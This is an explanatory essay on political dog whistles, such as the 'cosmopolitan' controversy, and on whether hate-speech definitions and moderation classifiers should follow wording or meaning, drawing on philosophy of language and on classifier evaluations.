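# Coded language and dog whistles as a test of whether hate-speech definitions should follow wording or meaning

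## Coded hate and the choice between wording and meaning

In politics, a dog whistle is an expression that conveys one message to the general audience and a second, often taboo, message to an in-group that knows the code. When the hidden message is contempt for Jews, Black people or another protected group, the result is hate speech that contains no hateful words. This makes hate speech hard to define. A definition that follows wording will either miss the coded attack or condemn innocent people who use the same word. If the definition follows meaning instead, someone has to work out what the speaker meant and may get it wrong. Platforms and AI companies face this choice whenever they define hate speech for a model.

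A 2019 speech by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shows how hard it can be to work out a speaker's meaning. In *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*, the prepared text of his address to nationalist thinkers in Washington, Hawley (2019) wrote, "It's time we ended the cosmopolitan experiment and recovered the promise of the republic." On the plain reading, he was attacking a social class: well-off Americans who run businesses and universities, think of themselves as citizens of the world, favour free trade and immigration, and look down on patriotism and religion.

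Hawley's critics heard a reference to Jews. *Senator's speech on 'cosmopolitan elites'*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, traces the worry to "rootless cosmopolitan", a smear that Stalin popularised in the mid-twentieth century, and adds that the Nazis also used "cosmopolitan" against Jews. The old accusation is that Jews are loyal to one another and not to the country they live in, and Hawley had described an elite whose "primary loyalty is to the global community". He had also complained of "money changing on Wall Street", and three of the four academics he named were Jewish. Paul Krugman, the New York Times columnist, wrote that any Jew who was not scared by the word "cosmopolitan" should "read some history".

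Hawley replied that "the liberal language police have lost their minds". He said he used "cosmopolitan" as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does, for a person whose first allegiance is to humanity. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some days later he posted a video in which Barack Obama described members of an international elite as "cosmopolitan in their outlook", and asked whether anyone would call Obama an antisemite. The columnist Rich Lowry (2019) saw "not a remotely plausible argument" that Hawley was targeting Jews.

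Others took positions in between. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found "nothing outwardly anti-Semitic" in the speech but asked Hawley to be more careful. Its regional director, Karen Aroesty, said in the Kansas City Jewish Chronicle's *Is it anti-Semitism?* that she did not think he intended any antisemitism, but she found it "completely understandable" that Jewish listeners heard antisemitic tropes, and not only in the one word. Nussbaum declined to comment on the speech, but told JTA that people have often applied the label to Jews to imply disloyalty.

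The transcript cannot settle this. A senator sending a signal to antisemites and a senator who had been reading Nussbaum could both have written that sentence. And if Aroesty is right, there is a further puzzle, because the listeners then heard a message that nobody sent, and it is unclear whether that message is part of what the sentence means. (Philosophers of language divide over whether to look to intent, shared code, audience understanding or effect.)

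### What a dog whistle is

A literal dog whistle is too high-pitched for humans to hear, but dogs hear it well. The political sense of the term began with pollsters. In October 1988, Richard Morin of the Washington Post described a survey in which about 15 percent more people said they were "very happy" when the alternative was "fairly happy". A Way with Words' *dog whistle effect* quotes his explanation: "Respondents hear something in the question that researchers do not." The pollsters had written the question themselves, without intending a secret message, and missed what respondents heard in it.

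Intent became part of the term's meaning later. Language Log's *Racist dog whistling*, which reprints a history by the lexicographer Ben Zimmer, places the term's move into politics in Australia in the later 1990s, when the Labor Party accused Prime Minister John Howard of "dog-whistle politics" over immigration. The phrase had reached Westminster by 2005, according to Word Histories' *meaning and origin of the political term ‘dog whistle’* (2023). Scholars now tend to include intent in the definition. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Saul adopts the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition for the most familiar kind of dog whistle, in which the speaker designs an utterance to allow two plausible interpretations, one of them a private message for part of the audience, and conceals that message from everyone else.

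The concealment gives speakers deniability, because they can tell anyone who objects that only the innocent meaning was there. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), the first large computational study of the subject, opens with Hawley's passage as an example. Mendelsohn and colleagues write that many listeners would take him to be criticising worldly people, while others "recognize it as an attack on the Jewish people". The word "recognize" assumes that the attack is there, but their account of how such a code works is still sound. Their glossary of 340 dog whistles includes respectable phrases such as "family values", emojis, and nonsense substitutes for slurs that white supremacists invented to get past filters.

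Dog whistles are easy to confuse with slurs, euphemisms, sarcasm and other implicit hate speech. Everyone who hears a slur hears the insult. A euphemism softens its subject without hiding it, so anyone told that a neighbour "passed away" understands that he died. Unlike sarcasm, which fails if no one notices it, a dog whistle works when no outsider notices it. Implicit hate speech is any speech that demeans a protected group without slurs or open statements. It includes hateful dog whistles, but much of it uses no code. For example, a jibe that affirmative action produces second-rate doctors names no race, but any listener who knows the policy can follow it. A polite phrase can also become a coded term. Saul's example is "inner city", which has come to work as a dog whistle for "Black" in American politics.

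Not every dog whistle is hateful. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political uplift, but evangelicals knew the phrase from a hymn about the blood of Christ. Saul suggests that they heard either a statement about Christ's power, which some Christians in her audiences told her would be heresy, or simply a sign that Bush was one of them. Bush's speechwriter Michael Gerson told journalists, "They're not code words. They're our culture," Baptist Press reported. Whether or not the phrase was code, it demeaned no one. A private message to an in-group is therefore hate speech only if the message is hateful.

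### What existing definitions point to

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* acknowledges that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The definition the UN uses for its own work covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people "on the basis of who they are". "Pejorative or discriminatory language" seems to refer to wording, but "attacks" and "on the basis of who they are" concern meaning, since applying them requires knowing what the speaker is doing and why. The UN adds that memes, gestures and symbols can convey hate speech, which allows for codes but doesn't explain how to interpret them.

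*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) collects twenty definitions, including this one. The Facebook policy in the collection refers to "a direct attack against people on the basis of what we call protected characteristics". Here "attack" is again a matter of meaning, but "direct" favours the wording, and a dog whistle is a very indirect attack. TheSample also includes a definition from the research literature by Thomas Davidson and colleagues, who in 2017 counted language that "is used to express hatred" towards a group or "is intended to be derogatory". This definition depends almost entirely on meaning, and "intended" refers specifically to the speaker's purpose. Under it, Hawley's sentence is hate speech only if he meant it that way.

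Very few of the twenty tell the reader what to do about codes. In the tabulation by Melis and colleagues only one counts as addressing implicit hate, and Google's chatbot Gemini wrote that one. (The tally looks slightly harsh, as another definition has the phrase "explicitly or implicitly".)

### Four test cases

Most real definitions mix the two approaches, but they are easier to compare separately. Under a wording-based definition, whether something is hate speech depends on the words or symbols used, whatever the speaker meant. Under a meaning-based definition, it depends on what the words convey in context, which someone has to infer. Four cases show how the definitions differ, using the examples "Kraut", a fairly mild slur for Germans, and "cosmopolitan".

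| Case | Example | Wording-based definition | Meaning-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A slur used to attack | "Krauts should go back where they came from." | Hate speech | Hate speech |
| B. A slur quoted in order to condemn it | "He called my wife a Kraut, and I told him to leave." | Hate speech (wrongly) | Not hate speech |
| C. An ordinary word used as hateful code | "The cosmopolitans own the banks and look after their own", with "cosmopolitans" meaning Jews | Not hate speech (wrongly), unless the word is on the list | Hate speech, if the reader knows the code |
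| D. The same word used innocently | "Singapore is a cosmopolitan city." | Not hate speech, unless the word is on the list (then wrongly) | Not hate speech, unless the reader suspects a code |

A rule based only on the key term must classify the attack with the slur and the quotation of it the same way, because both contain the same term. It must also treat the coded and the innocent uses of "cosmopolitan" alike. It therefore gets exactly two of the four cases right, whatever words are on the banned list. Adding "cosmopolitan" to the list would catch the coded use but wrongly flag the innocent one. A subtler rule could cover longer phrases, but speakers can rephrase to avoid them.

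A meaning-based definition gets all four right in principle. In practice, it goes wrong on the qualifications in the last column, and Hawley's sentence is an example. His critics grouped it with the coded uses and his defenders with the innocent ones, though both were applying a meaning-based standard.

Like a slur, a coded term also has referential uses, in which a writer reports, criticises or discusses the code. Every journalist who covered the row over the speech had to print the word.

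### Where the definition takes effect

One place is the moderation classifier, a program that labels posts as hateful or not. With a large language model, the operator can write the definition into the prompt, the instructions the model receives along with the post. Melis and colleagues tested how varying the definition affected three small open models, all far behind today's best, using the same 3,901 items from each of three collections. For Mistral, one of the models, a sentence explaining that hate can be implicit or coded cut the error rate on one group of harder hateful statements from 18.75% to 15.71%, compared with no definition. A sentence exempting attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions cut its error rate on innocent statements that look hateful from 34.81% to 23.26%. A single sentence in a definition can therefore change a classifier's error rate, though the other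 two models responded differently.

They also found that Llama 3, the best performer, misjudged 93.75% of the statements that quote hatred in order to condemn it, such as a sentence calling anyone who says "I hate gay people" a bigot. The definitions they wrote were based on "malevolent intentions", which is a matter of meaning. This suggests that a model can still respond to wording when its instructions define hate speech by meaning.

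In an older experiment, Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could give the covert meanings of terms in their glossary. It did so in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt neither defined "dog whistle" nor hinted that the meaning was secret, and in 43.7% when the prompt added only a definition. That is a large gain, but every term in the test was a known dog whistle, so the test did not penalize a model for finding hidden hatred in innocent terms.

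The definition of hate speech also affects what a chatbot refuses to do. One user might ask for a campaign speech against "cosmopolitan elites", and another might ask why that phrase alarms many Jews. If the chatbot's rule follows wording, it treats both requests alike and may turn away the person trying to understand the problem. If the rule follows meaning, the chatbot has to guess what the first user intends. A wrong guess can be worse than wrongly labelling a post, because the chatbot may in effect be telling an innocent person that they are a bigot.

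### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is an innocent item that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful items that the detector flags. Raising one tends to lower the other. A detector that flags every use of a term has perfect recall, but its precision is only as high as the base rate, the share of all uses of the term that are hateful.

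Take some invented numbers. Of 10,000 posts containing "cosmopolitan", 100 are hateful, a base rate of 1%. A detector catches 90 of them, so its recall is 90%, and it wrongly flags 5% of the innocent posts, which makes 495 false positives. Of its 585 flags only 90 are correct, a precision of about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a share *f* of innocent items wrongly flagged:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

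The same detector would have a precision of 97% on the test sets that Melis and colleagues used, where about 68% of the items are hateful. A good result on such test sets therefore gives little indication of how often the detector would falsely accuse people over a word that most of them use innocently.

A banned-word list is the extreme case because it flags every post that contains the term, so *r* and *f* are both 1 and precision equals the base rate, *b*. That may be tolerable for a slur that people mostly use as a slur, but for "cosmopolitan", on these numbers, 99 flags in 100 would be wrong. A detector that classifies posts by meaning can do better, but for nine in ten of its flags to be correct, with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent post in a thousand.

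## Definitions that follow the wording

The four test cases make a wording-based definition look hopeless, but there is a serious argument for one. It has three premises.

1. People must be able to know in advance what a rule forbids.
2. A rule must apply alike to friend and foe.
3. A judge or a machine should not guess at minds.

On this argument, the rule should therefore name specific words. Anyone can check whether a post contains a given word, and the answer does not depend on who wrote the post or what they were thinking.

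Few people would reject the first premise, which lawyers call fair notice, but it is less clear that notice requires a list of words. Laws against threats and fraud don't contain one, and people mostly obey them. A list might not even give notice, because a platform may keep it secret so that evaders don't learn which words to avoid, and then nobody can consult it. The best reply is that a person who threatens a neighbour knows it is a threat, but a person who writes "cosmopolitan" may not know that the word has a second meaning, and a published list would tell them. Evaders would read the list too, but they can do that with any clear, published rule.

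Hawley appealed to the second premise when he posted the video of Obama, implying that if nobody minds the word from Obama, nobody should mind it from him. But people can do different things with the same word. Two Black friends may greet each other with a slur that a stranger shouts at them as an insult, and it would be unfair to punish all three alike. Whoever writes the list also decides whose insults go on it. Defenders of lists can grant all this and still point out that everyone can see and dispute the bias in a published list, while someone who judges meaning can be unfair in a new way with each post.

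There is evidence that language models can judge the same wording differently depending on the group it names. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current language models test sentences built from 421 templates, changing only the group named. Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of the two, Hy4 Preview, classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A word list would have treated the two sentences alike, probably missing both.

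Critics of the third premise say that courts infer intent all the time, and that readers can get much of a sentence's meaning from the text itself. In "He called my wife a Kraut, and I told him to leave", for example, the wording shows that the speaker condemns the slur. That seems right for quotation, but it doesn't help with coded terms, because a coded sentence and an innocent one can be identical word for word. Courts can also question witnesses and take months to decide what someone meant, while a classifier has only the post and perhaps the thread around it.

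Even if all three premises are true, they support only a rule that anyone can check, which need not be a list of banned words. "No slurs except inside quotation marks" is about as easy to check as "no slurs". The premises also don't address how much hatred the rule covers. People who accept the argument are agreeing to let a lot of coded hatred go unpunished so that strangers or software don't decide what they secretly meant. Many reasonable people would accept that trade-off.

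### Word lists and toxicity scorers

A word list is simple to run. A program converts a post to lower case, splits it into words, compares each one with the list and flags any match. Most of the work is in listing variants. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary of 340 dog whistles contains more than 1,000 forms, not counting those made by swapping a letter for a digit to get past a filter.

Even a carefully built keyword list matches many irrelevant posts. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) describes a search for antisemitism by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. ISD searched more than 15 platforms using about 1,000 keywords it had developed over years of research, including slurs, coded terms and ideological phrases. Only 30 to 50 percent of the matches were relevant, so ISD had a language model classify every match. The model judged about 305,000 posts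 antisemitic.

As a moderation rule, the list would therefore have a precision of 30 to 50 percent, so a platform that deleted every match would be wrong at least half the time. Coded terms would probably be less precise on an ordinary platform, because the search covered 4chan, where antisemitism is common, and the keywords included slurs that have few innocent uses. The false matches did little harm to ISD's work because its second step removed the irrelevant posts.

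A toxicity scorer rates text with a trained neural network rather than a list of words. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It returns scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as "toxicity" and "identity attack". Each score estimates the probability that a reader would perceive that quality in the text. Developers build a scorer by asking people to rate a large number of comments, then adjusting the network's weights until its scores come close to those ratings. Jigsaw based one public competition on about 2 million comments from the platform Civil Comments. A publisher or platform using the scorer picks a cutoff and hides comments that score above it or sends them to a human moderator.

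Training can still turn the network into something like a word list. If most comments that contain a slur are abusive, the slur alone predicts the raters' verdicts well, and the network may weight it heavily whatever the context. The names of groups can gain weight in the same way, because people who attack Muslims tend to write "Muslims". In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. They estimated how much each word contributed to a score and found that the services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black".

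Coded terms have the opposite problem, because the score estimates what a reader would perceive and most readers see nothing wrong in a dog whistle. If the raters don't know the code, they mark the comment as harmless, and training teaches the network to score similar comments the same way. Even a scorer that predicted its raters' judgments perfectly would miss every dog whistle they missed.

### Swapping dog whistles into hateful sentences

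Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023) tested Perspective API on this using *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short English sentences with agreed labels of hateful or not hateful. Most of the sentences come from templates with a slot for a group, such as "Never trust a single word said by a ...".

Mendelsohn and colleagues filled the slot in 237 hateful sentence templates with an ordinary group name, a slur for the group, or a dog whistle. The slurs and dog whistles were racist (mostly anti-Black), antisemitic or transphobic, the three most common kinds in their glossary. For Jews, the ordinary names were "Jew" and "Jewish", and the dog whistles included "cosmopolitan", "globalist", "coastal elite" and "international banker". They used Perspective API to score the resulting 7,665 sentences for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack. The sentences with dog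 whistles had the lowest average scores on all three measures, for all three kinds of prejudice.

Surprisingly, slurs had a lower average toxicity score than ordinary group names, especially antisemitic slurs. Sentences with the N-word almost always scored above the same sentences with "Black", but other slurs pulled the average down, including a highly derogatory one for Jews. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective API may not have detected that these words refer to groups. Röttger and colleagues had found a hint of the same problem in December 2020, when Perspective API caught 98.6% of sentences like "I hate immigrants" but only 66.0% of attacks that used a slur. If the service did fail to link these slurs to groups, it worked rather like a word list that included "Jews" but lacked some of the slurs.

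The experiment is good evidence that Perspective API could miss coded hatred, but it rests on the assumption that the hatred was there. Someone who reads "coastal elites are disgusting" without context could fairly take it as a rude remark about rich people in New York and California, and a low identity-attack score would then be correct. The experiment also included no innocent sentences with the same terms, so it doesn't show how many of those a scorer would have to flag to catch the coded ones.

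According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this sort. Platforms are turning to language models instead.

No one seems to have published results for the same substitution on these newer systems. Wang and Song come closest, since their test sentences were from HateCheck. In September 2026, the four models, all from Chinese developers, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on innocent sentences) of between 0.953 and 0.966. Perspective API's 2020 figure works out at about 0.69. But HateCheck has no test for dog whistles. Röttger and colleagues left out anything that requires context beyond the sentence or lacks broad agreement on what counts as hateful,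 which excludes nearly every interesting use of a coded term. Even a perfect score on HateCheck therefore wouldn't show that a model can recognise the coded use of a word like "cosmopolitan".

The limited evidence on subtler hatred is older and not encouraging. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues tested the commercial services on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate. Perspective API missed 75.4% of the hateful items while flagging only 1.2% of the innocent ones, and Amazon's service missed 51.9%. Benzoni argues that newer systems, which compare the meanings of texts rather than their exact words, will also miss coded terms, because a successful one blends in with ordinary talk about food or entertainment. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

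### Innocent sentences flagged as hate

Röttger and colleagues also wrote innocent sentences that share vocabulary with hateful ones, so HateCheck is a good test for the opposite error of mistaking innocent sentences for hateful ones. The table gives the percentage of these innocent sentences that each of two systems classified correctly. One is Perspective API in December 2020, with a cutoff of 0.5 on its identity-attack score. The other is a classifier they made by training BERT, a Google language model, on about 25,000 labelled tweets.

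| Innocent sentence | Example | Perspective API | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes hatred to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Reclaims a slur | A member of the group uses the word with pride | 28.4% | 39.5% |
| Negates a hateful statement | "No immigrant deserves to die." | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Praises a group | "I love immigrants." | 54.0% | 21.7% |
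| Only mentions a group | "I live with two immigrants." | 84.1% | 20.6% |

Random guessing would have got about half of each right. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the systems had to some extent learned "overly simplistic keyword-based decision rules", such as the rule that slurs are hateful.

Identity words were still leading moderation software to flag harmless statements in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues gave Google's moderation service 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jews. It flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

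Current language models do much better with quotation. HateCheck has 173 sentences that quote hatred in order to condemn it, and in 2020 Perspective API got 27 of them right. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which had the lowest overall score of the four models, got 27 of them wrong. It flagged some sentences even though its output identified the quotation, and the reason given was that the text "repeats a derogatory phrase".

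Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. In tests by Melis and colleagues, Llama 3 misjudged 70.71% of HateCheck's examples of them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 short texts, each containing a slur for Black people, gay people or women. About half the texts came from Twitter and the rest from existing research datasets. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each text reclaimed the slur or used it to disparage, and Chance and Chang compared the majority verdicts with the systems' own. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was worst for the N-word, where no system scored above 0.04. WildGuard, a safety filter, flagged every reclaimed use.

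These figures may overstate the problems with today's best systems. The models are fairly old (GPT-4o is the best known of them), and WildGuard is designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not standalone posts. A deeper reason for the poor agreement is that annotators in the survey behind the data were told to assume the author belonged to the group, which the words of a post often don't reveal.

Dialect can produce a similar error. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which features of African-American English correlated more strongly with hate speech than features of white-aligned English. A scorer trained on such data may penalise people for the way they talk. The size of this effect in current systems is uncertain, partly because it is easy to confuse with the error on reclaimed slurs. GLM-5.3-Flash, another model Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 10.4% of innocent sentences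 about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

### Longer lists and listed exceptions

A list of slurs classifies only two of the four test cases correctly, A and D. It wrongly flags B, which quotes a slur to condemn it, and misses C, the coded attack. The natural fixes are to add terms or exceptions to the list.

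Lengthening the list works for terms that a hateful group coined and almost nobody else uses, but many codes are also ordinary terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary, such as "the Federal Reserve" and "bankers", have benign meanings that may well be more common than the covert ones. A platform that banned every term in the glossary would flag a large part of the business news. A long list is also always a little out of date, because new codes appear faster than anyone can add them.

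Exceptions look more promising, at least for B, but the right exception depends on meaning, so a program that only matches words cannot apply it. That exception would permit slurs that someone quotes in order to condemn them. A rule that instead permitted any slur inside quotation marks would still flag "He called my wife a Kraut, and I told him to leave", because the slur is not in quotation marks, and it would let through an attacker who puts quotation marks around his own insult.

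An exception for reclaimed slurs has the same difficulty. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes its policy as ordinary text, which let Chance and Chang add a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the exception made the model more lenient towards people who used slurs as insults too. Chance and Chang describe the drop as uniform, which is a little harsh, since it was about twice as large for reclaimed uses.

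Lists of protected groups can fail in the same way as lists of words. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model's stated reason was that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups". HateCheck's creators had counted immigrants as a group defined by national origin, so they plainly did not intend this literal reading.

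A rule that considers only wording can't include an exception for C and D. It could forbid "cosmopolitan" only when the word means Jews, but then someone has to decide when it does.

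## Intent, shared code, audience understanding and effect as kinds of meaning

People might judge whether "cosmopolitan" means Jews in a particular post by the writer's purpose, by how some group uses the word, by what readers understood it to mean, or by how it affected those readers without their noticing. These criteria can give different answers, so "follow the meaning" could be any of four different instructions.

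A 2014 dispute over race and poverty mixed up intent and shared code. Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", and of generations of men "not even thinking about working". *Code words in political discourse* (Khoo, 2017) records the responses. Barbara Lee, a Democratic colleague, called the remarks "a thinly veiled racial attack" and said that "inner city" and "culture" were "code words for what he really means: 'black'". Ryan replied that his remarks had "nothing to do with race" and that he was talking about poverty, including rural poverty, and the breakdown of families.

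Lee claimed both that Ryan had Black people in mind and that "inner city" is a code for them. Ryan answered only the first claim. He may have been sincere, and "inner city" may still be a code that he used unknowingly.

Suppose someone utters a sentence, and M is a hateful message such as "Black men are lazy". The four kinds of meaning are then:

1. Intent: the speaker chose the words so that at least some listeners would receive M.
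2. Shared code: some group regularly uses those words, in situations like this one, to convey M.
3. Audience understanding: a particular audience takes the speaker to be conveying M.
4. Effect: the words bring listeners' attitudes towards the targeted group to bear on their judgments, without the listeners noticing.

The definition of effect leaves out M because the words may sway a listener who never thinks "Black men are lazy". Calling this effect a kind of meaning is a stretch, but it is a large part of what people fear about dog whistles, and a hate-speech rule could in principle target it.

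### Intent

Kimberly Witten's definition of a dog whistle depends on intent, because the speaker must hide the second message on purpose. Witten wrote the first version as a student in 2008. In *The Definition and Typological Model of a Dogwhistle* (2023), she calls her updated definition "speaker-based" and adds an eleven-part model for telling dog whistles from puns, innuendo and inside jokes.

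The case for looking to intent is that people who call a remark bigoted are usually accusing the speaker. We don't call someone a liar for sincerely repeating a falsehood, and it seems equally wrong to say that someone sent a secret racist message they didn't know about.

Saul thinks Witten's original definition fits only one of four kinds of dog whistle. She sorts them by whether the speaker intends the dog whistle and by whether the people it works on notice the message. She calls a dog whistle "overt" if the people it works on notice the message, even though everyone else misses it.

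| | Overt: the target audience notices the message | Covert: the target audience does not notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | George W. Bush condemns the Dred Scott decision to signal that he opposes abortion | George H. W. Bush's campaign uses the Willie Horton advertisement |
| Unintentional | A puzzled rival condemns the Dred Scott decision too | Reporters replay the Horton advertisement in stories about the campaign |

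In the Dred Scott decision of 1857, the US Supreme Court held that no Black person could be a citizen. When a modern president said he disagreed with the decision, most people wondered why he bothered. Opponents of abortion understood, because they often compare it to Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Saul imagines a rival of the president who doesn't know the code. He worries that silence will make him look soft on slavery, so he condemns the decision too, accidentally telling anti-abortion voters that he is on their side.

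The Horton advertisement, from the 1988 presidential campaign, attacked the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, over a scheme that let prisoners out for short periods. Horton had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on such a release. Nobody in the advertisement mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black. It first ran briefly in a small area, and most of its reach came from news programmes that showed it repeatedly. Saul calls these repeats "amplifier dogwhistles" and thinks many of the journalists had no racial purpose.

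Under an intent definition, the journalists and the puzzled rival are not guilty of hate speech. That is a sensible way to judge them as people, but it is less useful to a platform that wants to limit the harm a clip does, because the clip is the same whoever shares it. Saul herself holds that people who unwittingly repeat a dog whistle are still accountable for its effects, even though someone else planned them.

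Conversely, a speaker can intend a coded message that listeners don't recognize. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, Quaranto imagines a speaker who has heard that "welfare" is a racist code, forgets the word, and says "Social Security" instead. Americans broadly support Social Security and have no racist code that uses the phrase, so the listeners hear a neutral or friendly remark. In another of her cases, someone says "states' rights" as a racist code to people who know only British English, and nobody recognizes the code.

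If intent were enough, both sentences would be hate speech. The speakers did try to do something bad, and we might think worse of them for it. But it would be odd to take down a post praising Social Security because its author has a poor memory. Witten's definition avoids this problem because it requires two plausible interpretations, and the Social Security remark has only one. But she has to appeal to something other than the speaker's intent to explain what makes an interpretation plausible.

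### A code that a group shares

A word's coded meaning may come from how other people use it. The philosopher Jason Stanley takes this idea furthest in *How Propaganda Works* (2015). As Saul explains his view, when news programmes keep showing pictures of urban Black people while talking about "welfare", the word comes to carry the message that Black people are lazy. Stanley calls this message not-at-issue content, meaning that listeners accept it without anyone putting it forward for discussion. If a man says "my wife and I like to do that", his listeners learn in much the same way that he has a wife. Stanley holds that every use of the word conveys the message and that the speaker cannot cancel it.

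This would have the same effect as a word list, since nobody could use "welfare" innocently. Saul gives a good counterexample, in which a Black speaker tells a left-wing Black audience that her mother was on welfare while she took the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. It is very hard to believe that the speaker has told them that Black people are lazy.

McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, ideology and trust*, gives a test that supports the same conclusion. If someone says "Elin is on welfare" and a listener asks what they have against social programmes, the speaker can coherently answer that they have nothing against them and ask why anyone would think so. But if someone uses a slur, as in "Elin is a Kraut", and then claims to have said nothing bad about Germans, the denial makes no sense, because the word conveys contempt by convention. McCready concludes that dog whistles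 do not convey their covert meanings by convention.

I would conclude only that the covert meaning is not part of the conventions all English speakers share. A small group could still have its own convention, and its members could deny the covert meaning because outsiders know only the ordinary one.

Quaranto builds her account on this idea. In her view, coded speech that passes for ordinary speech depends on two practices in which people use the same expression to send different messages. Every competent speaker knows one practice, but only some people know the other, and people can follow either in at least some of the same situations. For example, some American hospitals page "Dr. Strong" to call security staff to help with a combative patient, while visitors assume that somebody wants a doctor.

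The two practices explain deniability, because a speaker can always claim to have been following the ordinary one. They also explain how people can speak in code by accident. If the situation suits both practices and only some of the audience knows the narrower one, anyone who uses the expression sends both messages, whatever they had in mind. Quaranto uses "in-group" to mean everyone who can recognise the code, including those who hate it, so Barbara Lee is in the in-group for "inner city".

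Her main example is "law and order". Donald Trump used the phrase in 2020 against protests over police brutality, Richard Nixon had used it in 1968 against civil rights protesters, and defenders of white supremacy had used it after the Civil War. Quaranto argues that Trump's use could send a racist message because these earlier speakers had established the practice. She also cites a survey from the 2016 election, in which warmth towards the police was significantly related to vote choice among respondents high in racial resentment, but not among respondents as a whole. Racial resentment is a standard measure of the belief that Black people face little discrimination and get more than they deserve. The survey fits her account but is weak evidence for it, because it measured feelings about the police rather than reactions to the phrase.

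The word "bankers" is a harder case. The Populists, an American farmers' party of the 1890s, blamed bankers for the debts that were ruining their supporters, and historians have long argued about how far such talk was aimed at Jews. Many farmers did owe money to banks, so the word's ordinary meaning fit their situation. Whether "bankers" also had a narrower meaning, "Jews", depends on how many speakers and listeners of the time used it that way, which can't be determined from a single speech.

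On Quaranto's account, a farmer who complained about his mortgage to a crowd that included a few people who knew such complaints as antisemitic code would have sent an antisemitic message. The same would go for a politician today who attacks bankers on television, because some antisemites are bound to be watching. This seems to stretch "sent a message" too far. Quaranto can soften the result, because she separates what an utterance conveys from what we should blame the speaker for. She suggests that politicians owe their audiences some care in choosing words, which a farmer at a rally might not. But a rule that bans hateful messages would not make that distinction.

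A shared code need not be secret. In one of Quaranto's cases, a speaker uses "welfare" as a racist code and everyone present turns out to know it. The speech is therefore not covertly coded, but the remark is just as racist as it would be if some listeners didn't know the code. A definition of hate speech should therefore not require concealment, even though most definitions of a dog whistle do.

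### What an audience understands

Khoo rejects the idea that these words have hidden meanings at all. "Code words are not code for anything," he writes. "Inner city" means a densely populated urban area, and listeners do the rest themselves, in three steps:

1. The speaker claims that something is true of people in inner cities.
2. The listener already believes that people in inner cities are mostly Black.
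3. The listener concludes that the claim is about Black people.

We draw inferences like this all the time. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone reports that John went outside without an umbrella, and a listener who assumes that anyone out in the rain without one gets wet concludes that John got wet. The speaker never said so, and can deny it by rejecting that assumption. Ryan could likewise say that many people in inner cities are white.

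If Khoo is right, a definition based only on what the words themselves convey will never count "inner city" as hateful, because the racial content is in the listener's conclusion. That conclusion is not quite audience understanding as defined above, since a listener may conclude that a policy helps Black people without thinking that the speaker told her so. Lee went further and drew a conclusion about what Ryan was doing.

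The account is simple, but it has trouble explaining phrases whose exact wording matters. Bush surely couldn't have reached evangelicals as well with "power that works wonders" as with "wonder-working power", because the wording of the second phrase echoed the hymn. If only prior beliefs about the subject mattered, both phrases would have worked equally well.

The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready have an explanation for this. They think that a dog whistle tells the in-group what sort of person is speaking. As the *Introduction* to a 2023 journal issue on dog whistles describes their model, each expression has a social meaning alongside its ordinary one, and the social meaning narrows down the personas, or social identities, that a listener might assign to the speaker. The listener revises her estimate of who is speaking by Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of speakers with a certain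 persona, *u* is how often they use the phrase and *v* is how often everyone else does, then

probability of the persona, given the phrase = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*)

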